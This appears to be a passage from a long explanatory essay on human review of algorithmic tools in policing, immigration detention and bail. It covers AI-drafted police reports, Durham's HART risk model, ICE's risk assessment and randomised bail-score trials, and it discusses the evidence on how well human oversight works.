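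An officer's signature would be enough if the software made only obvious errors, because any officer who read the draft would fix them. Police in one Utah town learned to correct their drafts after the software reported that an officer had turned into a frog, a story retold by Techdirt. But catching an obvious error may also make an officer more confident in the rest of the report than he should be.

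Atstupenas also warned of automation bias, which may set in after dozens of accurate drafts. There is little direct evidence on how many errors police miss in these reports, but a very small experiment in *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025) is suggestive. Professional journalists used AI to turn articles into video scripts, and four of the six major errors in their work were AI errors they had missed. One journalist kept a nonsensical phrase about "training" railings and explained, "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing." Officers who attended an incident know more about it than the journalists knew about railings, but they also write many more reports.

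When officers check a draft only against memory, reading the draft may also alter that memory. Milne explains in *Should AI be helping police with their inquiries?* that inaccurate information can change what a witness remembers about an event. If the same is true of officers reading a draft, they could come to remember an invented detail and then certify it. A force could guard against this by having officers record a two-minute account before they see the draft. The recording would also have given Fenzel the original account he was looking for.

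### The time it takes to check

Police forces buy these programs mainly to save time. Scott Brittingham, an officer in Fort Collins, Colorado, told Duffy and Williams that a report that used to take him 45 minutes now takes 10. In a demonstration for Fox News' *Arizona sheriff’s office utilizing new AI program*, a deputy took five minutes to finish a report that normally takes 30. Some vendors have claimed savings of 80% to 90%, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*.

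However, a randomised trial of Draft One, published by Adams and colleagues in 2024, found no statistically significant time saving across 755 reports by 85 officers. Further analyses of more than 6,000 reports gave a similar result. One explanation is that officers already use templates and stock phrases, which are faster than writing from scratch. The trial doesn't rule out savings with newer versions, or for officers who find writing difficult.

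Hertfordshire's results were worse, with ADA adding an average of 18.5 minutes to each incident, or between 43 and 67 minutes to a shift. For incidents that led to an investigation, the interview took 6 minutes longer and the paperwork 48 minutes longer. DESIblitz reported a claim that the tool would save officers an hour a day, which is nearly the opposite of what the trial found. However, the one officer with dyslexia reported "huge" savings. The trial included too few incidents for firm conclusions, and its officers were still helping to develop the program.

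These figures give chiefs reason to be suspicious of very large time savings. If an officer, like Brittingham, saves 35 minutes on a report about a half-hour incident, watching the recording once at normal speed would use up nearly all the time saved. Brittingham may have a faster way to check his drafts carefully, perhaps by replaying only the important moments. But if a whole force reports savings of that size, its officers probably aren't comparing many drafts with the footage.

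Software could make the comparison quicker. *From Weapons to Events* (2026), which examines AI tools for body camera video, argues that anyone contesting an AI claim needs to know which section of footage it came from. If a draft linked each sentence to the seconds of recording behind it, an officer or defence lawyer could check a disputed threat without watching the whole incident. The links wouldn't show what the program had left out. They also couldn't support a statement that the officer smelled alcohol, so the report should name the officer as the source for it.

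A police force could then keep a record of which passages the officer had replayed before signing. This would show whether the officer had opened the footage, though not whether they had paid attention to it. A supervisor could also compare a random sample of signed reports with the recordings each month and count the errors that officers had missed. California agencies already keep the first drafts, so they could work out how many of those errors came from the AI.

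## Risk scores in police and immigration custody

A custody risk score forecasts what a suspect will do over the next two years, so a custody officer can't compare it with what happened, as an officer signing an AI-drafted report can. Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, used such forecasts to select suspects who could avoid prosecution. In the United States, ICE introduced a different kind of risk score in 2012 to recommend whom to detain.

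### What Durham's tool predicted

Durham Constabulary developed the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) with researchers at the University of Cambridge. Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*, call it one of the first algorithmic models a British police force put into operational use. The four authors include Sheena Urwin, Durham's head of criminal justice, and Geoffrey Barnes, who built the model.

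HART put each arrested person into one of three bands, according to what it forecast for the next 24 months:

- High: a new serious offence, such as murder, wounding, robbery, a sexual offence or a firearms offence.
- Moderate: new offences, but no serious ones.
- Low: no new offence.

Barnes built the model from about 104,000 custody events between 2008 and 2012. It used 34 facts about each suspect, mostly about criminal history. The others included age, gender, postcode and the number of intelligence reports the police held on the person.

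HART used a method called a random forest. It contained 509 decision trees, each of which sorted suspects by a series of questions and ended with a vote for one band. Each tree was built from random selections of past cases and of the 34 facts, so their votes often differed. The band with the most votes became the forecast.

*Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers* (Urwin, 2016) gives examples of these votes. One suspect got 198 votes for low, 196 for moderate and 115 for high, so the forecast was low risk, by a margin of two votes. Another got 414 votes for high. A custody officer who saw only the bands would not have known how much closer the first forecast was.

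HART forecast arrests in the Durham area rather than offences. Urwin examined three suspects whom the tool had rated low risk but the police later arrested for a serious offence, the worst kind of error it could make. The police took no further action against two of them, and a court acquitted the third. Some people HART labelled dangerous may therefore have done nothing, and others it labelled safe may have committed offences that the police never linked to them.

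### The decision that HART informed

In 2017, the BBC's *Durham Police AI to help with custody decisions* reported that HART would help officers decide whether to keep a suspect in custody. Lawrence Sherman, a Cambridge criminologist involved in developing the tool, suggested using it to decide whether to hold someone for a few more hours, grant bail or remand them. But the usual grounds for detention before charge concern evidence, and HART's two-year forecast has no bearing on them.

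Durham's documented use of HART was narrower. Police used it to help decide who could join Checkpoint, a scheme for adults they could otherwise prosecute. Participants agree to a four-month contract that forbids reoffending and can require sessions on problems such as drug use or debt. They get no criminal conviction if they complete the contract, but can be prosecuted for the original offence if they break it.

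Durham Constabulary's *Application for Goldstein Award* lists nine conditions for joining the programme. The suspect must live in the area, for example, and there must be an admission or enough evidence to charge. The eighth condition is that the suspect "must score moderate on the forecasting model". People who scored high or low therefore lost a chance to avoid a conviction. If HART overrated a low-risk suspect as moderate, the mistake could help that person.

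This list is hard to reconcile with the claim that HART only gave advice. Oswald and colleagues write that custody officers kept their discretion and had to use their own judgement, partly because they often knew things the model didn't. But if the force applied its list literally, an officer could keep a moderate scorer out of Checkpoint but could not let a high scorer in. Checkpoint had also been selecting moderate-risk suspects for a trial since August 2016, yet Urwin wrote that December that custody staff still couldn't see the forecasts, which means they couldn't have overruled them.

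Checkpoint seems to have worked. The trial randomly assigned 356 moderate-risk suspects to Checkpoint or the usual process, and 35% of the Checkpoint group reoffended within two years, compared with 48% of the others. This supports the scheme but not the use of HART to decide who can join it, because everyone in the trial had a moderate score. High scorers might have benefited just as much.

### Choosing which mistakes to make

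Durham considered it much worse for HART to give a low rating to someone who then committed a serious offence than to give a high rating to someone who then stayed out of trouble. "Not all errors are equal," Urwin told the University of Cambridge. The first mistake would mean there was a victim, while the second would burden the suspect and take up police time.

A simplified version with only two ratings shows the effect of that preference. Suppose that overlooking a dangerous suspect is *c* times as bad as overrating a safe one, and that a suspect has a probability *p* of committing a serious offence. The expected harm is then *p* × *c* for a low rating and 1 − *p* for a high one, so the high rating is better whenever *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *c*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If overlooking someone is three times as bad, the threshold drops to 25%, and the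 tool should give a high rating to many people who will probably not commit a serious offence.

HART had three bands, so it had no single threshold of this kind. The force decided which errors it most wanted to avoid, and Barnes built the random forest to make them rarer, which made errors in the other direction more common. Big Brother Watch's *A Closer Look at Experian Big Data and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) quotes Oswald and colleagues acknowledging that they had deliberately made false high ratings more likely.

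Urwin tested the finished model on the 14,882 custody events that Durham recorded in 2013, none of which Barnes had used to build it. The table converts her results into numbers per 1,000 custody events.

| Forecast | Serious offence followed | Only lesser offences followed | No offence followed | Forecasts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (185) | 63 | 100 | 22 | 34% |
| Moderate (510) | 49 | 325 | 136 | 64% |
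| Low (305) | 7 | 58 | 240 | 79% |

HART's forecasts were right 62.8% of the time overall, down from an estimated 68.5% on the data used to build it. Forecasting "moderate" for everyone would have been right 48% of the time. Only about a third of the people with a high forecast were later arrested for a serious offence.

The BBC reported that HART's high forecasts were accurate 88% of the time and its low forecasts 98% of the time. By HART's own definitions, the figures should have been 34% and 79%. The 88% matches the share of people with a high forecast who had any new offence recorded, including minor ones, and the 98% matches the share of people with a low forecast who had no serious offence recorded.

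Urwin too emphasised the low band, concluding that Durham could be "98% sure" of avoiding the worst mistake if officers followed the forecasts. That is a real achievement, but people got into Checkpoint with a moderate score, not a low one, and nearly one in ten people with a moderate forecast went on to commit a serious offence. There were seven times as many of these mistakes as of the kind Durham feared most, and their share of all cases had risen from 2.25% when the model was built to 4.88%. Durham had apparently decided how heavily to weight each kind of error with custody decisions in general in mind, and those weights did not fit the one decision that HART is known to have informed.

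HART gave more false high ratings in 2013 because its patterns fitted the new suspects less well. Urwin explains the changes that year by saying that HART became more cautious in response to a rise in serious offending, but the model was finished before 2013 and could not have adjusted to that rise. Her validation used new data, but it was not fully independent because the people assessing the tool had also developed it. Urwin helped to run the project, and Barnes supervised her thesis.

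### How officers' forecasts compared

In the autumn of 2016, Durham asked custody officers to make their own predictions without seeing HART's. Urwin compared the two sets for 888 suspects and found that they agreed 56% of the time, compared with about 45% expected by chance. The officers predicted a serious offence for 6% of suspects, while HART did so for 15%. The officers agreed with only about one in ten of HART's high-risk forecasts.

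Urwin suggests that officers avoided both extremes because they didn't want to be badly wrong about anyone. Big Brother Watch points out that HART was meant to pick out dangerous people whom officers would miss, so it could help only if officers sometimes accepted a high rating they disagreed with. But the more readily they did that, the less their sign-off protected the two thirds of high-rated people whose rating was wrong.

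Barnes later followed up suspects from September 2016 to October 2017 to see whose predictions had come true. According to *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* (Thompson, 2022), HART was right 53.8% of the time and the officers 52.2%. Of HART's low-risk forecasts, 78.8% were right, compared with 66.5% of the officers'. These results were preliminary and came from the person who built the tool. Overall accuracy is also an odd way to judge HART, because its designers had given up some accuracy to avoid particular mistakes.

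Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police* calls HART's 53.8% accuracy no better than flipping a coin. That comparison is unfair because HART chose among three outcomes, so random guesses would be right a third of the time. The comparison with officers is more damaging, because HART, with 509 trees and a five-year archive, beat a sergeant's judgement by less than two percentage points.

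### Postcodes and intelligence reports

Campaigners objected most strongly to HART's use of postcodes. One of its two postcode measures came from Mosaic, a marketing product by the credit agency Experian that sorts neighbourhoods into types such as "Asian Heritage" and "Disconnected Youth". Oswald and colleagues themselves described how using postcodes could create a feedback loop, in which the police pay more attention to areas with high forecasts, make more arrests there, and then use those arrests to build the next version of the model.

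The designers told a parliamentary inquiry that living in a particular postcode had no direct effect on the result, because the model combined it with all the other facts in thousands of ways. This doesn't answer the objection, because a postcode that changes the votes of some decision trees can still change a suspect's band. The team did plan to remove one of the two postcode measures.

The count of intelligence reports deserved at least as much criticism. People forecast as high risk had an average of 71 reports, while people forecast as low risk had fewer than two. HART took no account of whether a report was true. People the police watch closely will collect reports whether or not they are doing anything wrong, so this measure could create a feedback loop, as a postcode could.

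Suspects would also have struggled to challenge a forecast. The forest contained more than 4.2 million decision points, and Oswald and colleagues admit that understanding them would take a huge amount of time, even if Durham published them all. Urwin answered a similar criticism in Parliament by saying that nobody can see inside a police officer's mind either. But a custody officer has to write down the grounds for a decision and can be questioned about them in court.

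The best argument for a human decision was that HART used only data from Durham's own systems, so a man with a long record of violence in Newcastle could have looked harmless. A custody officer could easily correct this by checking the national records, but had no comparable way to correct a high rating based on 71 intelligence reports of unknown quality.

Oswald and colleagues proposed ALGO-CARE, a checklist for police forces that want to use such tools. Its first question is whether the tool is advisory and a human officer keeps the discretion to decide. Other questions include how suspects learn that a force has used an algorithm, and whether the force can justify the algorithm's rate of each kind of error. They add that algorithms should not influence some decisions at all, because those decisions affect people too seriously.

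According to Thompson, Durham stopped using HART in September 2020 because of the resources needed to keep refreshing the model and meet legal and ethical requirements. Fair Trials says the force used it until 2021. By then, HART had assessed 12,200 people, many of them more than once, and about 15% of its forecasts were high risk. Durham hasn't released figures on how many of these people it charged or sent to Checkpoint.

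### ICE's shrinking list of recommendations

ICE introduced its Risk Classification Assessment in 2012, as part of an Obama administration attempt to detain fewer people who posed little risk. The tool combines database records with answers from an interview and rates each migrant low, medium or high for danger to the public and for risk of absconding. It then recommends what to do, and an ICE supervisor makes the final decision.

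Koulish and Evans (2021), in *Punishing with Impunity*, trace what happened to the four original recommendations, using data that they obtained under freedom of information law. (A bond is a sum of money that secures a person's release and that they can lose if they don't turn up for their case.)

| Recommendation | From 2012 | From 2015 | From 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detain without bond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
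| Detain, with a suggested bond | Yes | No | No |
| Leave it to the supervisor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Release | Yes | Yes | No |

The Department of Homeland Security said it had removed the release recommendation to match an executive order by President Trump, according to a statement quoted in ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*. The Intercept (2020) compares the resulting tool to a stopped clock and blames the Trump administration's immigration agenda, although the bond option disappeared in 2015, when Obama was president.

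Throughout these changes, supervisors could still release people. The tool also kept producing risk scores, so a supervisor might see a low score next to a recommendation to detain. But a supervisor who wanted to release someone in 2018 had no support from the system, and would have had to explain the decision alone if the person later committed a crime. Koulish and Evans found that by 2019 ICE was detaining nearly everyone without bond, whatever their risk level.

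The score could never have mattered much for many of these people. Federal law required ICE to detain about 18% of those in its custody. Almost 55% were in fast-track procedures and had no date to see an immigration judge, so the supervisor may have been the last person to consider whether to detain them. Most people with a high score for absconding got it automatically because they were in a fast-track procedure, even if they had family in the country and a strong reason to attend their hearings.

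### Why supervisors overrode the tool less often

According to a government review cited by Vice, supervisors overrode nearly 22% of the tool's recommendations in its first year. After ICE changed the algorithm in 2014, they overrode 7.6%.

In *Manipulating Risk*, Evans and Koulish (2020) attribute the fall to changes that ICE made to the algorithm to reduce the number of overrides. During the national launch, ICE had told supervisors that they could override recommendations in order to follow their local office's existing policy on detention and bond. The new version scored some criminal offences differently and moved the boundaries between risk levels, so that characteristics that had counted as low risk now counted as medium. A fall like that could also mean that the tool had improved, or that supervisors had begun to accept its output without much thought.

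ICE changed the tool to match the supervisors' corrections. This can improve software if the corrections are right, but nobody had shown that the people supervisors chose to detain were more likely to abscond or commit crimes. The tool was meant to restrain officers who detained too many people, but ICE weakened it because those officers resisted it.

The supervisors were willing to disagree with a computer, so automation bias would not explain this history. Koulish and Evans blame a punitive culture among ICE officers as much as the changes to the algorithm. Requiring a human to make the final decision offers little protection when the human is more likely to choose detention than the software is to recommend it.

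An override rate therefore means little without the direction of the overrides. ICE could publish, for each risk level, how many people its supervisors detained, released on bond and released without bond. If supervisors detain low-risk and high-risk people at almost the same rate, as Koulish and Evans found, the assessment isn't affecting the decision.

Release rates were important in *Velesaca v. Decker*, a case that detainees brought in New York in 2020. According to data the New York Civil Liberties Union obtained, ICE's New York office released about 47% of low-risk people between 2013 and June 2017, but only about 3% in the following two years. The detainees argued that the office had adopted a policy of releasing almost nobody, although the law required it to consider each person individually. A federal judge granted a preliminary injunction ordering the office to make individual decisions.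 He did not have to decide whether the algorithm was accurate, because the complaint was that nobody was really making the decision that the supervisor signed.

### The federal memorandum on high-impact AI

In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for how federal agencies use AI. Its strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on people. Law enforcement risk assessments of individuals are presumed to be high-impact.

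An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its likely impact and monitor its performance. It must also train the staff who operate it, provide suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement, for example if meeting it would seriously obstruct critical operations.

ICE's supervisors would probably satisfy the human oversight requirement on paper, since they make the final decision. Monitoring and appeals would do more for the people in custody. Monitoring could show that the recommendation no longer varies with risk, and an appeal would bring in someone who hadn't made the original decision.

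However, the memorandum may not apply to ICE's tool. Its definition of AI leaves out systems that only follow rules written by people, and the Risk Classification Assessment adds up points from a table that officials wrote. HART, which learned patterns from past cases, would have counted as AI. It makes little difference to a detainee whether a machine or an official decided how the score is calculated, so a sign-off rule for risk scores should cover both kinds of tool.

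### Forecasting violence in prisons

In July 2025 the Ministry of Justice announced an AI tool to predict violence in prisons in England and Wales. It uses factors such as a prisoner's age and past involvement in violence in custody. Prison officers are supposed to use the forecasts to judge the threat on a wing, and to step in or move prisoners before a fight begins.

A prisoner who is moved keeps the same legal status but can lose a job, a course or a cell near people they trust. Moving prisoners also makes the forecast's mistakes very hard to detect. If an officer moves a man and no fight follows, the record won't show whether the move prevented one or the forecast was wrong. Durham could compare HART's forecasts with what happened in 2013 because nobody had acted on them. The prison service could do something similar by running the tool on past records, or by recording its forecasts for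 a few months before showing them to staff.

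## Risk scores before bail judges, and what the studies found

Researchers have had a better chance to study how people use risk scores in American bail courts than in police forces. A pretrial score estimates how likely an arrested person is to miss a court date or commit a crime before the case ends. A judge sees the score at the first hearing after the arrest, then decides whether to release the person and on what terms.

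### How the score reaches the judge

Dane County, Wisconsin, uses the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk assessment tool developed with funding from the foundation Arnold Ventures. Staff in the court clerk's office look up the defendant's record and calculate three results from nine factors. Two are scores from 1 to 6 for the risks of missing court and committing a new crime, and the third is a yes-or-no flag for the risk of violent crime. The factors include age and criminal history but not race or gender.

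A fixed formula combines these results with local policy to recommend either a signature bond or cash bail. A signature bond releases defendants on a signed promise to return, while cash bail requires them to deposit money first. The judge, who in Dane County is a court commissioner, can follow the recommendation, modify it or ignore it.

The judge also has information that the score lacks. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports that this always includes a police officer's sworn account of the incident. The defence lawyer may add that the defendant has a job or family in the area, and the prosecutor may say more about the arrest or past offences.

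### Why wrongful detentions disappear from the data

In 2018, Commissioner Brian Asmus had to decide on bail for a man who faced several misdemeanour charges and had missed court once before. Asmus thought it was a close call and followed the PSA's recommendation of a signature bond. PBS Wisconsin reported that the man came to court with his family two months later and had no new offences, but broke his promise in October. If Asmus had set bail that the man couldn't pay, nobody would have learned what the man would do if released.

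Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Suppose that a judge sees 100 defendants, releases 80 and detains 20, and that we somehow know what all of them would do if released:

| | Would offend or miss court | Would do neither |
|---|---|---|
| Released (80) | 16 | 64 |
| Detained (20) | 8 | 12 |

The judge has made 28 mistakes, but the court's records show only the 16 wrongful releases. The records don't distinguish the 12 people detained unnecessarily from the eight who would have caused trouble, because all 20 were in jail. A judge who learns from these records will learn to detain more people, because extra detentions can reduce the number of visible mistakes but never increase it.

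The missing outcomes also make it hard to test a score. If the software would have released ten of the 20 detainees, the records can't show whether it was right. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) reports the same problem with small loans. The lender knew whether approved borrowers had repaid, but had no repayment records for the applicants it had refused.

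Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show how a randomised trial can partly solve this. If a court shows the score to the judge in a random half of cases, both halves should contain about the same number of people who would offend or miss court if released. Nobody knows that number, but it cancels out when researchers compare the halves:

change in unnecessary detentions = change in all detentions + change in wrongful releases

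Suppose the judge in the example sees another 100 similar defendants, this time with risk scores, and detains 18. Of the 82 released, 15 offend or miss court. That is two fewer detentions and one fewer wrongful release, so there must be three fewer unnecessary detentions. Researchers can calculate this drop without knowing that the number of unnecessary detentions fell from 12 to nine.

### The randomised trial in Dane County

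Dane County ran such a trial from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the judge received a printout of the score only if the number was even. The prosecutors who brought the charges couldn't see which number was next.

The early analyses cover 1,891 hearings from the first year, one per defendant. The table uses the counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues published.

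| | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings | 943 | 948 |
| Judge agreed with the recommendation | 659 (69.9%) | 716 (75.5%) |
| Judge was more lenient | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Judge was harsher | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |

The 75.5% agreement rate is a poor measure of the software's influence, because the judge made the recommended decision nearly 70% of the time without seeing the recommendation. Showing it produced a net shift towards it in only about one decision in 18. The judge also granted 705 signature bonds in each group, so the score slightly changed who got them but not how many people did.

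Seeing the score did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no sign that it helped the judge know when to disagree with it.

Judges made every decision in the trial, but Ben-Michael and colleagues could still set limits on how well the PSA would have done alone. They had the least information about cases where the PSA recommended a signature bond and the judge set cash bail, so they calculated the best and worst possible outcomes for those cases. Even allowing for that uncertainty, always following the PSA would have imposed cash bail unnecessarily on more people, without clearly preventing more crime or missed hearings.

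Whether that makes the judge better depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. For violent crime, the judge's decisions were preferable even if unnecessary cash bail was counted as only about a third as bad as a signature bond for someone who then committed a violent offence. For missed hearings, the judge was clearly preferable only if unnecessary bail was counted as at least 1.6 times as bad as a missed hearing. The researchers tried a wide range of weightings, and none clearly favoured the software.

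*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, January 2024) reported the final results. Commissioners responded to high scores. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the score was available and 58% when it wasn't. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference.

28% of all defendants in the group with scores committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the group without them. The groups also did not differ significantly in missed hearings, days in jail or the measures of racial fairness.

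Griffin and colleagues offer two likely explanations. One is that the score was not very informative in Dane County, where defendants rated high risk for missing court missed it only modestly more often than those rated low risk. The other is that bail itself made little difference. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave if released on a signature bond but not if they had to pay a small cash bail.

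If the second explanation is right, even a commissioner who knew exactly when to override the software could hardly have changed the crime figures. The decision still mattered to someone who had to find $500 to get out of jail. A sign-off can therefore matter to the defendant even when no benefit appears in the outcome data.

The trial has limits besides covering only one county. The judge in the early data decided cases both with and without scores, and could have learned what the PSA tended to recommend and applied it when the printout was missing. That would make the score's effect look smaller than it was. The lawyers on both sides could also see the score when it was available, so the trial measured the effect of giving it to the judge and the lawyers together.

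### A language model in the judge's place

Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave Llama 3, an open-source language model, the same facts about the defendants that staff use to calculate the PSA. They told it that it was a judge in Dane County and asked it to choose between release and cash bail and explain its choice.

In every group the researchers examined, Llama 3's decisions were harsher than the human judge's and imposed far more unnecessary cash bail. Its overall error rate was also higher, and it was not clearly better at identifying the people who would offend or miss court.

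This is weak evidence about language models in general. Llama 3 is now old, and the researchers tried only one prompt, in which they told it to set bail if the risks were "too high" without defining that threshold. A model could rank defendants well and still set the threshold far too strictly. The model also had neither the police officer's account nor anything the lawyers said. Still, the result is a useful warning against assuming that a fluently explained decision is a sensible one.

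### Kentucky and the habit of going back to normal

Kentucky made risk assessments mandatory statewide, which gave researchers a much larger but less controlled experiment. Megan Stevenson studied the change in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* because almost nobody had measured what such tools did in practice. In the first months, the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept. More than half of that gain had disappeared by the start of 2016. Stevenson's explanation was that judges "were going back to their prior ways".

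By a different measure, judges followed the tool very little. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculate that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 4 percentage points, from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the tool. The first measure probably looks better because it includes people who would previously have been released after paying bail.

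These are comparisons over time, so other changes in Kentucky's courts could explain part of the rise or the later fall. But a more recent Texas study, *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025), found an even quicker return to normal. Travis County introduced its scores overnight, so the researchers could compare defendants who came to court just before and just after the change. Bonds that required no money rose by 6.5% and pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but neither effect lasted beyond two months.

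### Recommendations as cover for the judge

Judges may follow a recommendation because it protects them from blame, even if it gives them no new information. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright tested this in Kentucky, where judges already had risk scores before the state added explicit recommendations. If judges only wanted information, adding a recommendation based on the same score should not have changed their decisions.

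Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that a judge who releases someone against advice takes the blame if that person commits a crime, while a judge who follows the advice can share it. ICE's supervisors lost this kind of protection when the agency removed "release" from its tool's recommendations.

Albright's figure can be consistent with Stevenson's small effects because it is for marginal cases, where a judge could easily have decided either way. A recommendation can strongly influence those cases and have little effect on the rest.

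In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, these judges became much more likely to follow the algorithm's recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to normal soon afterwards, and the number of defendants who offended or missed court changed little.

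The judges were probably responding sensibly to what voters could see. A newspaper can report a crime by someone a judge released, but it can't report that a detained person would have committed no crime if released. Public scrutiny therefore makes judges more careful only about releasing people who might commit crimes.

### Overrides and race

A judge who can depart from a score may do so more readily for some defendants than for others. Criminal Legal News reports that Kentucky judges more often ignored advice to release moderate-risk defendants when the defendants were Black. The magazine credits this 2019 finding to Stevenson, though it probably comes from Albright (2019), *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*. It also quotes Stevenson as saying that judges treated "moderate" as low risk for white defendants and as a sign of higher risk for Black defendants.

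A later study by Stevenson and Doleac found a similar pattern in Virginia's sentencing courts, where Black defendants received longer sentences than the algorithm's advice suggested. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), reviewing the field in *Man and Machine*, think judges' bias may explain these departures. The pattern alone doesn't prove bias, because judges may also have known something relevant that the researchers couldn't see.

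Dane County's final results showed no such effect on racial fairness. But a court can easily check whether its judges override scores evenly by comparing override rates for Black and white defendants with the same score and recommendation. This comparison doesn't require knowing what detained people would have done if released.

### Do overrides improve decisions?

Researchers need those missing outcomes to find out whether overrides improve decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimated them for bail cases in a US city, using data from October 2016 onwards. Its method relied on courts assigning cases to judges more or less at random.

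A lenient judge releases some people whom a strict judge would detain. If both judges see similar defendants, researchers can use the behaviour of those the lenient judge releases to estimate what the strict judge's detainees would have done if released. They still have to make assumptions about defendants whom every judge would detain.

Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most chose which cases to override no better than chance. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm by using information it lacked.

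Additional case records suggested how the better judges beat the algorithm. They were less likely to release people accused of violence against an adult, or people whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although such an address did little to predict whether a defendant would offend or miss court. The sample included only 62 judges, so the group that beat the algorithm was very small.

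This looks like the opposite of Dane County, where the judge did better than the software would have alone. The studies used different tools in different places, and the PSA apparently ranked people poorly in Dane County. An override is more likely to help when the recommendation is poor, so a general rule about how often judges should follow scores would be a mistake.

A stronger algorithm might help much more. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe work by Kleinberg and others, who trained a machine learning model on past bail cases. In simulations, following the model could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. The judges tended to focus on the current charge, so they released high-risk people accused of minor offenses and jailed low-risk people accused of serious ones.

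Those gains would require judges to follow the model's recommendations, but judges in these studies did not consistently follow any tool. A better model would probably produce only part of the gains.

### Experiments with people who aren't judges

Researchers can avoid the problem of missing outcomes by asking volunteers to predict what past defendants did after their release. Green and Chen did this in 2019, showing an algorithm's prediction to only some participants. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, seeing the prediction made participants more accurate, but they were still less accurate than the algorithm alone.

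The algorithm also reduced the number of Black and white defendants whom participants wrongly considered risky, but its effect on participants' judgements of high-risk defendants differed by race. Everyone in the algorithm group received its advice, so participants must have differed in how they used it, as the judges in Kentucky apparently did.

In another 2019 experiment, by Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. Volunteers in such experiments have no legal training, face no lawyers and have no reason to fear press criticism of their decisions. They also read short, clear descriptions, whereas a judge has to pick out what matters from police reports and lawyers' arguments.

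Whether people judge a case before or after seeing an AI's advice may matter as much as the advice itself. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes two experiments in which participants judged cases from testimonies. When the AI was wrong, participants who gave their own verdict before seeing its assessment were closer to what the testimonies indicated than those who saw the assessment first. Seeing a correct assessment first gave no reliable advantage in the larger experiment.

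Courts could ask judges to note a provisional decision before they open the score. That would create a record of every case in which the score changed a judge's mind, which an agreement rate can't provide.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, who ran the experiments with Chen, later argued that governments should stop treating human oversight as their main protection against bad algorithms. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he surveyed about 40 policies that call for such oversight and found that they rest on the untested assumption that people can do what the policies expect of them.

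He argues that when a government wants to use an algorithm that may be inaccurate or unfair, it reassures the public by requiring a person to make the final decision. But people are bad at telling when an algorithm is wrong, so they follow some of its bad advice and reject some of its good advice. The requirement therefore does little to prevent harm, yet it makes the algorithm acceptable. If something goes wrong, the agency and the company that built the algorithm can blame the person who signed.

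Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to provide evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan before the agency adopted it.

Evidence from Dane County supports part of this argument. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) announced that staff would print scores for every eligible defendant in custody from 3 January 2020, four years before the final results showed no benefit. When the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* reported those results, it noted that commissioners "are not required to follow" the recommendations. This is true, but it isn't a reason to give them a score that barely separates risky defendants from safe ones.

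There is less support for the common argument that judges simply obey the algorithm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign of over-reliance in the studies they reviewed, and in Virginia the algorithm's influence on judges shrank over time. If most judges override badly, as Angelova and colleagues found, automation bias isn't the main problem. Green's conclusion doesn't depend on automation bias, though, because a person who rejects good advice at random is no better a safeguard than one who accepts everything.

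One reply to Green is that judges know things the score can't include. A defendant may have just started a job, or a police officer's account may describe a threat to a particular person. The best judges in Angelova and colleagues' study show that such information can improve decisions. But having it isn't enough, since 90% of the judges in the study could also use such information and still did worse than the algorithm.

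A court might try to learn from its best judges, or let only them depart from the score. It would first need to identify them, which takes many cases and statistical work that few courts could do. Telling judges how their past overrides turned out would be easier, but the court could do this only for people they had released, because wrongful detentions leave no outcome to report.

One defense of judges who override risk scores is that bail decisions involve more than predicting risk. A judge may release a woman with a fairly high risk of missing court because in jail she would lose her job and be separated from her children. Researchers who count only crimes and missed hearings may record her release as a mistake. This defense is less convincing where judges must by law consider only those risks, and it can't justify overrides that fall more heavily on Black defendants.

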